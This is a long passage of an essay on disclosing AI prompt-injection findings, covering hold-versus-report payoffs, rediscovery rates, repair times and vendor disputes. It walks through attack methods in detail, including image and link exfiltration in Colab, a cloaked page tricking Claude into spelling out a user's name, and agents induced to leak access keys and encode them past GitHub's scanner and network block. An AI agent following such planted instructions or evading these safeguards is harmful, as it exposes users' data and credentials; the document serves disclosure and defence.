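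The risk of expiry matters just as much. If *d* rose to 0.8, perhaps because the gadget was an injection that only a weak model followed, holding would be no better than reporting even for a finding that earns nothing.

When *V* is much larger than *v*, holding can be the better choice even if the hunter is unlikely to complete the chain. With the same *d* and *q*, a Chrome hunter choosing between $500 now and $250,000 for a full chain would do better to hold if the chance of completing it were above 0.4%. For a Copilot injection worth $1,000 now and $8,000 as part of a critical attack, the chance would have to be above 25%.

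Hunters differ in how likely they think they are to find a more serious flaw. In interviews reported in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), three specialists in severe flaws said they cared mainly about the largest rewards. Three other hunters chose programmes by the rewards for low- and medium-severity flaws, mostly because they thought they were unlikely to find anything more serious.

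The model leaves out several things that could change a hunter's decision. It counts a held finding as worth nothing unless the hunter completes the chain, although a hunter who gives up could still report it. If *v* stayed the same and the finding survived, that option would raise the break-even reward from $300 to about $811. Completing a chain also takes time that the hunter could spend on other bugs. A hunter who needs a steady income may not want to wait, since with these figures only 7% of held findings lead to a payment. The model also leaves out any effect on the hunter's standing and any penalty for breaking a platform's rules.

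The model's most serious omission is harm to users. In the model, a hunter who loses a finding to somebody else loses a possible bounty, but if that person is an attacker, users may lose their emails, passwords or money. Users also remain exposed to a flaw that the vendor might have fixed, while the hunter looks for a missing link that has a one in ten chance of turning up at *p* = 0.1.

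## The case for reporting a partial finding at once

A researcher who reports a partial finding at once may give up a larger bounty, but the vendor can then fix the flaw before anyone uses it in an attack. The best example in an AI product is Johann Rehberger's November 2023 report to Google. He reported that an assistant could leak a user's data, but only if the user pasted the attacker's text into the chat.

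### The Google Colab report

Google Colab is a service for writing and running code in notebooks, documents that combine code, text and results. In late 2023 Rehberger noticed that it had a new assistant, Colab AI, which Google later renamed Gemini in Colab. As he describes in Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* (2024), the system prompt told the model not to display images. Google seems to have known that an image's address could be used to leak data, and to have relied on the model to follow the instruction.

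Rehberger got around it by giving the model the pieces of an image command and asking it to join them, with the previous chat message inserted into the image's address. When Colab loaded the image, it sent the message to an outside server. The exfiltration channel worked, but an outsider had no practical way to use it because the assistant did not yet read notebooks. A victim would have had to copy the attacker's text into the chat. Rehberger thought the severity was low.

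Rehberger reported it on 29 November anyway, because he was certain that Google would eventually include the notebook's content in the prompt. People share notebooks, so an attacker could then hide instructions in one. He explained in the report that the flaw would probably become high severity once Google made that change. Google confirmed and fixed the flaw but paid no reward, and it closed the ticket in January.

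In 2024 Google did begin adding notebook content to the prompt. Rehberger planted instructions in a notebook that made the assistant talk like a pirate, which showed that indirect injection now worked. But the earlier fix stopped such instructions from sending data out through an image. Without it, someone who used the assistant in a stranger's notebook could have had data stolen without clicking on anything.

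Clickable links remained a risk. Colab normally shows a confirmation page before a link takes the user to another site, but Rehberger found that links to Google's own domains skipped it. One of those domains hosts Apps Script, the scripting service he and his colleagues had used in the Bard attack. In his new demonstration, the assistant asked the user for personal details and put them into a link along with the notebook's code. When he clicked the link, a script he controlled recorded the data in it.

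Google might have found the image problem itself when it reviewed the new feature. But it had already considered images and chosen an instruction as the safeguard, so it might well have trusted that instruction again. Rehberger's report proved that the instruction did not work. The case is also a favourable example because his prediction came true, and researchers have less reason to write about expected features that never arrived.

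### How one fix can block many attacks

Suppose an AI email assistant reads emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages, and can send data out through images, links and web requests. An attacker can pair any of the four inputs with any of the three outputs, which makes 12 possible routes for stealing data. If the vendor trains the model to resist one wording of an injection, all 12 may remain open to another wording, whereas blocking images from outside servers closes four of them. A researcher who reports the image channel can therefore help prevent attacks that nobody has designed yet.

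Google made a fix of this kind to Generative AI Studio, a tool for developers in which Rehberger had found a similar leak. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*, Google appears to have stopped the product from rendering links and images in the model's answers. An attacker could no longer reopen that leak by rewording the prompt.

Different attacks can use the same open channel, as two examples involving Google's coding tool Antigravity show. Willison quotes one researcher's warning that attackers could hide instructions in code comments or documentation and send data out through an image. 0DIN, which publishes research on AI vulnerabilities, describes an attack that put instructions in a web page's title, disguised as an error log with a recovery procedure. The instructions made Antigravity find a planted access key and put it into an image's address. Blocking outside images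 would have stopped both attacks.

Vendors sometimes fix a channel for stealing data even when the attacker needs a separate flaw to use it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594* (2026) describes such a channel in Claude Code, where an injection could make the tool request files from an attacker's repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face counted each request as a download, so the attacker could encode stolen data in the pattern of requests and read it from the download counts. The attacker first had to get untrusted text into Claude Code by some other means, but Anthropic fixed the channel and thanked the reporter, and the flaw has its own CVE.

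A vendor may also know about a missing step that outsiders would struggle to find. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that began with a prompt in a web address. Such a link ordinarily only filled in the chat box, and the user still had to press Enter. The researchers repeatedly asked Copilot why a prompt could not run automatically, and one of its answers revealed an undocumented addition to the address that made the prompt run as soon as the page loaded. Without that addition, Varonis could have reported only a link that filled in a text box, which is easy to dismiss, but Microsoft's engineers could have searched their own code for the missing part.

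In the Colab case, Rehberger had to guess at a future feature, while Google could check its plans. The vendor's knowledge helps only if the report reaches someone who has it. At GitLab, for example, the product team gets involved only after the security team has accepted a report.

### How often two people find the same flaw

The risk of waiting to report a flaw depends partly on how likely someone else is to find it in the meantime. Two 2017 studies estimated this likelihood for ordinary software and reached very different results.

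*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity. It counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if at least two parties, one of which could be the vendor, had reported it independently.

| Software | Share that a second party also reported |
|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 10.8% (195 of 1,798) |
| Firefox (browser) | 14% |
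| Android (phone operating system) | 21.9% (77 of 352) |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | About 3.5% (2 of 57) |
| All four | 12.7% |

The best-known example of rediscovery is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that went unnoticed for just over two years before two teams found it within days of each other. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) found a much lower rate. They obtained data on more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. The flaws were unknown to vendors when a group of researchers collected them between 2002 and 2016. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws. CyberScoop reported that the figure was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. The exploits had an average life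 expectancy of 6.9 years, although about a quarter lasted no more than 18 months.

The studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Herr and colleagues could count a second discovery only if it came after the first report but before the flaw became public, since later finders had little reason to report it. RAND studied secret flaws and counted a second discovery only once it became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article about whether governments should keep flaws secret, notes that RAND's dataset is also small and possibly unusual. Neither study would normally detect an attacker who found a flaw and used it quietly.

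A bug hunter who holds a finding falls between these two cases, because the vendor doesn't know about the flaw, as in RAND's data, but other hunters are testing the same product, as with Chrome.

A simple formula shows how the risk grows with time. If *r* is the chance that somebody else finds the flaw in any one month, the chance that nobody finds it in that month is 1 − *r*. If *r* stays constant and the months are independent, the chance that somebody has found it after *t* months is

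1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ.

At 5% a month, this gives 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, over six months.

| Monthly chance (*r*) | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, close to RAND's rate | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 2%, close to Android's rate if spread over a year | 6% | 11% | 22% |
| 5% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 15% | 39% | 62% | 86% |

The 30% chance of losing a finding in the earlier payoff model would be about 6% a month over six months, well above either study's rate. The 30% also included the chance that the vendor would fix the flaw on its own.

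The results for Chrome and Android suggest that discoveries tend to cluster in time rather than occur at a constant rate. A new feature or a newly published technique can prompt many people to look at once. A hunter who waits only a few weeks may therefore still take on much of the risk of waiting.

The formula also doesn't distinguish attackers from other researchers, who may be most of the people who find a flaw second. If one in ten were an attacker, the monthly rate would be 0.5% instead of 5%, and the chance that an attacker had found the flaw within six months would fall from 26% to 3%. The attacker would still need the rest of the chain. Even a 3% chance might be too high for a product with millions of users if the vendor could remove the risk with a small change.

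*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Firefox and of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, treats the value of a report as depending on the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw before the vendor's own staff could find and fix it. The study found that discovering and patching vulnerabilities made it harder for attackers to find them.

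### Why the rate for prompt injection is unknown

AI programmes do not appear to publish figures on how many of their injection reports are duplicates. Such figures would be hard to interpret because two injections that use the same image channel could count as one flaw or two. Thacker complains that programmes merge different flaws, which suggests that programmes don't all count the same way. Automated reports add another difficulty. Herr and colleagues had to correct the first version of their study partly because Google's testing software had generated some of the duplicates.

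The rate of rediscovery may be higher for prompt injection than it was for ordinary software in 2017. Researchers often try a technique from one AI product on the next. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) reports that the Copilot attack of that name, which began with a prompt in a link, used a feature that other security companies had already examined in ChatGPT and Perplexity. Researchers who use checklists such as the lethal trifecta also look for the same few ways of getting data out. But an injection that depends on a particular wording may stop working before anyone else finds it.

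In one case, more than one party seems to have found the same flaw in Claude's web browsing tool. In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) describes looking for a way to steal what Claude remembers about its users. Claude receives a summary of the user's recent conversations and can search older ones. It can also open web pages, so Paul wanted it to open a web address containing the user's data.

Anthropic had anticipated the simplest version of this attack. Claude could open an address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or a page that Claude had already opened linked to it. Claude therefore couldn't add a name to an address and open the result, but Paul controlled the links on his own website. His home page had a link for each letter of the alphabet. Each of those pages linked to pages that added a second letter, and so on. When he asked Claude to spell out his name, it followed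 one link at a time, and his server recorded "a", "ay", "ayu" and the rest.

At that point Paul had a partial finding, because he had openly asked Claude to reveal his own name to his own server. To turn it into an attack, he needed a page that would persuade Claude to reveal somebody else's name. Several attempts failed. He then made the site look like a coffee shop's website behind a security check from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from bots. The page told AI assistants that they had to identify their user letter by letter before they could enter.

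In *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, Willison (2026) reports that the attack revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already identified the problem internally. It has since closed the channel by stopping the browsing tool from following links on the pages it fetches. The fix also means Claude can no longer click through a website in the same way, which was a useful ability.

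If Anthropic's account is right, Paul's work on the coffee shop earned him nothing because Anthropic already knew about the channel. He might have been paid if he had reported the alphabet links alone before Anthropic found the flaw, but Willison doesn't say when that was. The channel was also still open when Paul tested it, so a vendor's knowledge of a flaw does not protect users until the vendor acts on it.

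In another case, covered by SecurityWeek, Anthropic marked a report from a researcher named Guan as a duplicate. Guan had found a flaw in the sandbox that limits which servers Claude Code can contact. An attacker could put a hidden character in the middle of a server's name. The filter read the approved domain at the end of the name and allowed the connection, but the operating system stopped reading at the hidden character and connected to the attacker's server. The flaw was present from October 2025 until April 2026, around the time Guan reported it.

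Oasis also lost credit for one of its Claude findings to another researcher. These cases show that researchers do independently find the same flaws in AI products, but calculating how often this happens would also require the number of findings that only one person reported.

### How long repairs take

A vendor cannot start fixing a flaw it does not know about, so any time a researcher waits to report the flaw delays the repair by the same amount.

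According to Red Hot Cyber, Varonis disclosed the Reprompt attack on Copilot to Microsoft on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft released a fix 135 days later, on 13 January 2026. During that time, a user who clicked an attacker's link could have kept losing data even after closing the chat. If Varonis had found the first step of the attack six months earlier and held it back, Microsoft would have missed a chance to start the repair six months sooner.

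*Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, describes an attack that began when a user asked xAI's chatbot Grok to summarise a web page. Instructions on the page could make Grok send the attacker the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation. Adversa reported this to xAI and to its HackerOne programme on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and did not answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, 11 weeks after the report, and Adversa published its account the next day, leaving out the text needed to carry out the attack. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026), in Ars Technica, also reported that Grok was still leaking data.

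| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colab: image leak | 29 November 2023 | Ticket closed in January 2024 | About 5 to 9 weeks |
| NotebookLM: image leak | 4 December 2023 | By 19 April 2024 | Up to 137 days |
| Copilot: Reprompt | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 135 days |
| Copilot: CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |
| Grok: instructions on a web page | 3 June 2026 | Still open on 19 August 2026 | More than 11 weeks |

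NotebookLM is Google's tool for asking questions about a collection of documents. Rehberger reported its image leak five days after the one in Colab, but Google took much longer to fix it. Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* (2024) says that Google confirmed the flaw but had not fixed it after 132 days, when Rehberger published. The same researcher can therefore get very different results from reporting the same kind of leak to the same company.

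The table is not a fair sample of repair times, because it contains only cases that the finders chose to publish, and slow repairs make more interesting stories. Varonis and Adversa also sell security products. Still, the only partial finding in the table was repaired the fastest. Google needed to change only how Colab displayed images, whereas Microsoft had to deal with three flaws in CoSnitch.

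CoSnitch and Reprompt also both delivered a prompt through a link and took data out through web addresses. Microsoft knew about both attacks when it released the Reprompt fix in January, yet it did not patch CoSnitch for another seven months. The January fix apparently did not close the whole route. Preventing Copilot from sending any private data in web addresses could have blocked the theft in both attacks.

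### What attackers are already trying

The harm from delay also depends on how many attackers are looking for the same weaknesses. Last Week in AI (2026) reported that Google researchers saw a 32% increase in malicious prompt injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. Most were fairly unsophisticated, and the researchers did not see significant numbers of advanced attacks that used published exfiltration prompts.

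If attackers rarely used published techniques, they probably found few of the weaknesses that hunters kept to themselves. So holding a partial finding for a few months in early 2026 would most likely have done no harm. Varonis also saw no evidence that attackers had used CoSnitch in the eight months before Microsoft patched it.

However, such evidence can miss careful attackers. Paul's website showed its false security check only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. It would have shown a person or an ordinary search engine a coffee shop page, so a scan of the public web could have missed the injection. A web scan would also miss an injection that an attacker sent by email or put in a private document.

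Attackers may need less time to exploit a flaw than a vendor needs to fix it. Ablon and Bogart found that the median time to develop a working exploit for an exploitable vulnerability in ordinary software was 22 days. An injection may take less time, because the attacker writes it in plain language and can copy much of it from published research. If attackers become more interested in prompt injection, a researcher who has delayed reporting a channel may not notice in time for the vendor to close it.

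### Unpaid, unwanted and rejected reports

Early reporting often costs the researcher money. Rehberger received nothing for the Colab report, and he could have shown a zero-click theft if he had waited until Google added notebook content. By reporting early, he helped Google and its users but gave up the chance of a reward. A researcher with a salary can accept that more easily than one who lives on bounties.

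Programmes could share the benefit more fairly. Microsoft already pays for some findings of moderate severity, and Google could have paid Rehberger when the feature he predicted arrived. Public credit, as with the download-count channel in Claude Code, also has some value. Embrace The Red notes that Google has triaged, fixed and rewarded similar findings differently, so a researcher can't easily predict what an early report will earn.

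A vendor could also object that it would receive too many minor reports if everyone reported every odd behaviour immediately. This is a good reason to be selective about partial findings, but not to hold back those that identify a specific weakness. Rehberger's report showed that data reached an outside server and named the planned feature that would make this dangerous. If he had reported only that the assistant would talk like a pirate, Google would have learned almost nothing it could use.

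Early reporting is therefore most useful for exfiltration channels, unexpected ways for outside text to reach the model, and ways around an approval step. A new wording that makes a model ignore its instructions is less urgent unless it defeats a defence the vendor relies on. Such a wording did so in Colab, where the instruction not to display images was the only apparent safeguard.

Some vendors reject useful reports. In *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, Willison quotes Rehberger, who says he answered xAI's questions for several weeks before the company closed all of his reports as "Informational". Techzine describes a report about data theft through Claude that was initially ruled out of scope. Anthropic later called this a mistake and said that data theft was covered, but that the situation Rehberger described was already publicly documented. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude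 Code* reports that Rehberger got the tool to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, and that Anthropic told him the tool was working as designed.

These rejections are a weak argument for holding back a partial finding, because Rehberger had already shown that an attacker could steal data or run code. A complete attack may be more persuasive than a single step of one, but the vendor may still reject the report.

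Even a rejected report gives the vendor a chance to connect it with later ones. Rehberger's data theft attack on Claude used an attacker's API key, as Claudy Day later did. Anthropic had therefore been told about a similar way to steal data before Oasis combined one with hidden text in a link.

Programme rules can also stop a researcher from reporting. Adversa used a version of its Grok technique to get past Gemini's safety rules, but did not report this to Google because Google's disclosure programme did not cover jailbreaks. By August the technique worked much less often on Gemini, and Adversa could not tell whether Google had changed its filters, the model or both.

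If an early report fails, the researcher can still finish the exploit chain, and users are no less safe than if the researcher had kept the finding private.

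## The case for publishing when a vendor declines a report or fixes it quietly

If a vendor closes a report, the researcher can also make the finding public. Publication warns users, who may be able to protect themselves even if the vendor does nothing, and lets outsiders judge whether the vendor was right to close the report. But it also reveals the finding to attackers.

In coordinated disclosure, a deadline, commonly 90 or 120 days, keeps a vendor from delaying publication indefinitely by never finishing a fix. The researcher can extend it if the vendor is making progress, as Måløy did twice for Microsoft over the Word attack. Full disclosure means publishing the technical details whether or not a fix exists. Some people do this without telling the vendor, but the researchers in the cases below all reported privately first.

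### When the vendor says there is nothing to fix

Coordinated disclosure keeps a flaw secret to protect users until a fix is ready. If a vendor calls a behaviour harmless and declines to change it, no fix is coming, and the vendor can hardly object that publication would endanger anyone. Suppose a researcher reports that an email assistant obeys instructions in calendar invitations, and the vendor closes the report as informational. Users have a reason to know about the behaviour if the vendor is wrong, and publication would only cause the vendor a little embarrassment if it is right.

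The argument applies to fewer closed reports than it seems to, because vendors also close reports about real dangers. "Out of scope" may mean only that the programme won't pay, and a vendor that marks a report as a duplicate may already be working on the flaw. A researcher can find out by asking whether the vendor plans a change and whether it objects to publication on a particular date. If the vendor asks for more time, it has more or less conceded that there is something to fix.

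Even then, programme rules may prevent publication. For example, someone who publishes without the written confirmation that Anthropic requires could lose their safe harbour. Publishing a partial finding also gives the missing step to any researcher or attacker who already has the rest of the chain.

### Comment and Control: one weakness in three coding agents

GitHub Actions runs programs automatically when something happens in a code repository. Maintainers might use it to start an AI agent whenever someone opens an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026), the security engineer Aonan Guan describes how a stranger could take over three such agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

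All three agents read text that outsiders could write, and all three could run commands on a machine that held the project's access keys. They could also post to GitHub, so the attacker did not need a server to receive the stolen keys. Guan named the technique after "command and control", the term for systems criminals use to direct hacked computers.

Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. It copied each pull request's title into Claude's prompt and put no limits on Claude's tools. Guan wrote a title that told Claude to run `ps`, a command that can list a machine's running programs and their settings, including keys. Claude ran it, and the tool posted the keys in a comment as a "security finding". The keys also appeared in the run's log, where an attacker could collect them with less risk of being noticed.

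Guan reported this to Anthropic in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal more sensitive data, such as GitHub access tokens. It could, and Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100 in November. The score barely changed because Anthropic had already rated the attack critical. Anthropic could have answered its question from its own code, which gave Claude's process every setting on the machine.

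Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The company blocked `ps` and added security advice to the documentation. Guan points out that another command reads the same information. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he had not tried a full bypass of the fix, but said the tool still had much more access than a code reviewer needs.

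Guan worked on the Gemini attack with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. They opened an issue and added comments, one of which contained a fake "trusted content" section, and Gemini publicly posted its own access key. Google paid $1,337, according to Guan and SecurityWeek, though The Next Web calls the amount undisclosed. Google then added warnings to Gemini's system prompt but did not change its tools. Google had relied on the same kind of safeguard in Colab, where Rehberger got around it.

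Copilot Agent was better protected, and Guan had to defeat three safeguards. He hid the instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display but Copilot reads. A maintainer would see an ordinary request and start the attack by assigning it to Copilot.

| GitHub's safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| Withhold keys from the commands that Copilot runs | `ps` read the settings of other programs on the machine, which still had the keys |
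| Scan Copilot's changes for anything that looks like a key | Copilot encoded the keys, so the scanner did not recognise them |
| Block connections to servers that GitHub has not approved | Copilot put the encoded file in a pull request on GitHub, which is an approved server |

GitHub closed this report as informational. It called the behaviour a known issue that posed no significant risk, and said it could not reproduce it. Guan had shown the stolen keys from the start, and now replied with the filter from Copilot's own code. The filter showed that GitHub had tried to prevent this leak and failed, which is harder to dismiss as expected behaviour. GitHub then reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It still described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation", but said the report had "sparked some great internal discussions".

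The danger from hijacking the three agents was limited because GitHub Actions, by default, does not give a project's keys to pull requests that outsiders submit from their own copies of the code. Guan says some projects change this setting but does not estimate how many.

### What users miss without a CVE or an advisory

A security advisory is a public notice of which product versions have a flaw, what an attacker could do with it and how users can fix it. The Next Web reported in April 2026 that none of the three companies had published an advisory or obtained a CVE for Guan's findings.

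This matters most for software that customers update themselves. Many projects pin the version of each tool they use so that an update cannot break their work. A project that did this with Claude Code Security Review would have kept running the version that allowed `ps`. Scanning tools look for versions with a known CVE, so they would not have flagged it. A vendor can also use an advisory to tell maintainers to replace their keys, because updating the tool does not cancel a key an attacker has already copied. A new paragraph in the documentation is unlikely to reach people who set up the tool months earlier.

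Anthropic handled a milder flaw in Claude Code very differently, the channel that leaked data through Hugging Face's download counts, which an attacker could use only with a separate injection. An Anthropic engineer published an advisory on 13 June 2026, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316*, and the public record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), followed ten days later. OSV's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), lists the affected versions, from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163, and a severity of 6.0. GitLab also lists the flaw, as *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), in its database for scanning the software a project depends on. Users could therefore get an automatic warning about this partial finding, but not about the complete attack, which had a severity of 9.4.

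One likely reason is that Anthropic had properly fixed the milder flaw, an overly broad list of approved addresses, and could name the version that corrected it. The review tool had no safe version, because blocking `ps` had left the weakness in place. But users arguably need a warning more when no safe version exists, and an advisory could have told them to restrict the agent's tools and keys.

A flaw can get a CVE even if an attacker needs prompt injection to exploit it. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26268* describes a flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor, where an agent hijacked through prompt injection could change the settings of Git, the program that tracks changes to code. Git would then run the attacker's commands outside Cursor's sandbox. The entry lists version 2.5 as the fix.

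### Publishing when the deadline passes

By the middle of August 2025, Rehberger's series for that month, the Month of AI Bugs, had covered ten products or groups of products, including ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code and Google's coding agent Jules. Some vendors had fixed the flaws, and two flaws, in Cursor and GitHub Copilot, had CVEs. But Willison found "an alarming number" of cases in which the vendor had done nothing within 90 or 120 days. Rehberger said in several posts that he was publishing so users could protect themselves and "make informed risk decisions".

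Willison noticed that fixing most of the remaining flaws would have made the products much less useful. Jules, for example, had unrestricted internet access, which let an attacker control it remotely but also let it download whatever software a task required. A deadline is unlikely to make a vendor give up a feature like that. A customer who knows about the problem can still keep passwords away from Jules, or not use it on code that strangers can edit.

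Secrecy would not have kept all of these flaws from other people. Another researcher, Elad Beber, had independently reported one of them, in Anthropic's software that gives models access to files.

### Publishing after the vendor closes the report

In May 2026 the security company Permiso published an attack on ChatGPT that OpenAI had marked as a duplicate. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes a web page with instructions added near the end. When a user asked ChatGPT to summarise the page, it wrote a normal summary followed by a false security alert about a new device added to the user's account, with the attacker's link. The alert appeared in ChatGPT's own reply, with nothing to show that it came from the page.

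In another version, the reply contained a QR code. A user who scanned it would open the attacker's site on a phone, where any protection on their computer would not apply. ChatGPT also loaded the attacker's images automatically, which revealed the user's IP address, browser and the time of the summary.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 April | Permiso reports the flaw through Bugcrowd |
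| 30 April | OpenAI marks the report "Not Reproducible", citing too little detail |
| 1 May | Permiso sends a revised report, which OpenAI marks "Not Applicable" and later a duplicate |
| 7 May | Permiso asks for further discussion of the impact |
| 29 May | Permiso publishes |

Permiso's first report probably made triage harder because its title described the problem as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs inside another site's page. Permiso's published account doesn't demonstrate any, and the revised title omits the claim. The remaining effects are persuasive phishing and a small leak of technical data, with no theft of conversations. OpenAI could reasonably have rated this as less serious than data theft, but could not easily have called it harmless, since the false alert appeared in a reply that the user had good reason to trust.

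The duplicate label weakens Permiso's case for publishing after only 30 days, because OpenAI already knew about the problem and might have been working on it. But Permiso's timeline includes no date for a fix, and someone who files a duplicate report usually can't see progress on the original.

Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI, waited much longer before it published a flaw in Cursor. The dispute centered on the same labels, although the flaw did not involve prompt injection or even a language model. In Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, Aaron Portnoy explains that Cursor looked for Git in several places on a Windows computer, including the project folder the user had just opened. If that folder contained a file called `git.exe`, Cursor ran it without asking. Portnoy put a copy of the Windows calculator, renamed `git.exe`, in a project, and calculators kept opening while the project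 was open.

Mindgard reported this on 15 December 2025 and got no answer until Portnoy asked on LinkedIn for a security contact. Cursor's head of security blamed a failed automation and invited Mindgard to the company's private HackerOne programme. The programme closed the report as informational and out of scope. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reopened the report, reproduced the flaw and confirmed that Cursor had the details. Requests for updates in February, March and April went unanswered, according to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*. Mindgard published on 14 July 2026, 211 days after its first report.

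In its public reply, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor took responsibility for not replying promptly to the researcher but defended the decision. It said that attacks that depend on a malicious project are generally out of scope because customers choose which projects to open. It recommended Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode.

Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* answers that developers open unfamiliar code to find out whether it is safe. Workspace Trust was off by default, and its restricted mode disabled the AI features that people buy Cursor for. Mindgard also separates bounty eligibility from the need for a fix, which Cursor's reply had conflated. A company can decide what it pays for, but a report that earns no bounty may still describe something the company should fix.

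Mindgard has the stronger case in this exchange. Several other Git tools had already fixed flaws of this type by looking for Git only in trusted places, and Cursor eventually did the same. In its August update, Cursor said that a planted `git.exe` no longer runs and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

### The objections to publishing

The most serious objection is that publication helps attackers, especially if the vendor has no complete fix. Mindgard's demonstration requires only a renamed file. Permiso printed the text of its injections and Guan linked to a working example, but Adversa left out the text of its attack on Grok.

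Withholding details protects users only if those details are hard to work out. Once someone knows that ChatGPT will display links and images from a page it summarises, a malicious instruction is easy to write. The details can also help defenders. In a post on Cursor's forum, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a customer reported testing a recent version with a planted `git.exe`, which apparently no longer ran. Without Mindgard's description, the customer would have had to trust Cursor that the problem was fixed.

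Publication is also easier to justify if users can protect themselves from the flaw. Mindgard told administrators how to block the file from running in project folders, and advised everyone else to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable virtual machine. Guan advised maintainers to give each agent only the tools and keys its task requires. ChatGPT's users had fewer options, since they could distrust links in summaries but the attack works by making a link look trustworthy.

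Nobody appears to have counted how often attackers use AI flaws after publication. Three days after Mindgard's post, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a note to MITRE's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), the CVE record for the flaw. The note lists a proof of concept but no known attacks. Three days is too short to tell whether the post did harm.

Another objection is that security companies profit from the attention. Mindgard's reply to Cursor ends with an offer of a free checklist for managing AI risk, and Permiso advertises its security platform above its research. A commercial motive doesn't make a finding false, and HackerOne reproduced the Cursor flaw independently. But it can affect how a company describes a flaw. Mindgard calls this one critical, while the CVE record lists a score of 8.7 or 8.8, depending on the version of the scoring formula,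 both rated "high". Publicity also gives companies a reason to publish early, so a deadline announced in advance is more convincing than one chosen afterwards.

Vendors can also object that CVEs suit AI services poorly. OpenAI changes ChatGPT for everyone at once, so users have no version number to check or update to install. The Next Web adds that prompt injection is less a bug in the code than a behaviour of the model, and that the available fixes are partial. These are good reasons not to issue a CVE for every successful prompt injection, but they do not apply to Claude Code Security Review or Cursor, which customers install and update. Even for a hosted service, a vendor can publish a dated notice of what could have leaked and when, so that affected users can change their passwords. Microsoft went further and assigned a CVE to EchoLeak, although Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers.

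### Whether publication changed what vendors did

| Finding | Vendor's action before publication | Time from report to publication | Known change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Paid $100, blocked one command, changed the documentation | About six months | None |
| Copilot Agent | Closed the report, reopened it, paid $500 | Not stated | None |
| Rehberger's series | Varied; many flaws unfixed | 90 or 120 days for many of the unfixed flaws | Not recorded |
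| ChatGPhish | Marked the report a duplicate | 30 days | None |
| Cursor's `git.exe` flaw | Programme closed the report, HackerOne reopened it, then silence | 211 days | Public reply, a CVE from another company, confirmation of a fix |

Publication seems to have had little effect on the companies in Comment and Control. Anthropic and GitHub had already paid and made whatever short-term changes they intended. GitHub reversed its decision because of technical evidence that Guan sent privately. Press coverage drew attention to the missing advisories, but none of the articles reports that a company then issued one.

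Permiso's timeline ends on the day it published, so it is too short to judge the effect on OpenAI. An older case suggests that publicity can prompt OpenAI to act. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw* reports that Rehberger tried to tell OpenAI about a way to leak conversations, received no response and published. OpenAI then added checks that partly closed the leak.

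The evidence that publishing had an effect is better at Cursor, although the fix reportedly came first. According to the customer on the forum, press reports quoted a spokesperson who said that Cursor had addressed the flaw on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. Mindgard said the flaw was still present in the latest version it had tested. Both statements can be true if Cursor released the fix after that test. After seven months, a fix one day before publication is unlikely to be a coincidence, but nothing public shows when Cursor learned of Mindgard's plans.

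Publication changed what Cursor told its customers. Its first public statement came after Mindgard's post, and the customer complained in a thread that it did not say whether the code had changed. The CVE came from VulnCheck, a vulnerability research company, and listed only version 3.2.16 as affected, so a scanner that relied on it could miss other vulnerable versions. The customer's security team had suspended use of Cursor because it had no official statement that the flaw was fixed. Cursor later confirmed the repair in the same thread, called the criticism "fair feedback" and promised to work on how it communicates such problems. Mindgard's private reports had produced none of this in seven months, perhaps because no customer could act on a flaw that only Cursor, HackerOne and Mindgard knew about.

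## Whether triage recognises a dangerous partial finding

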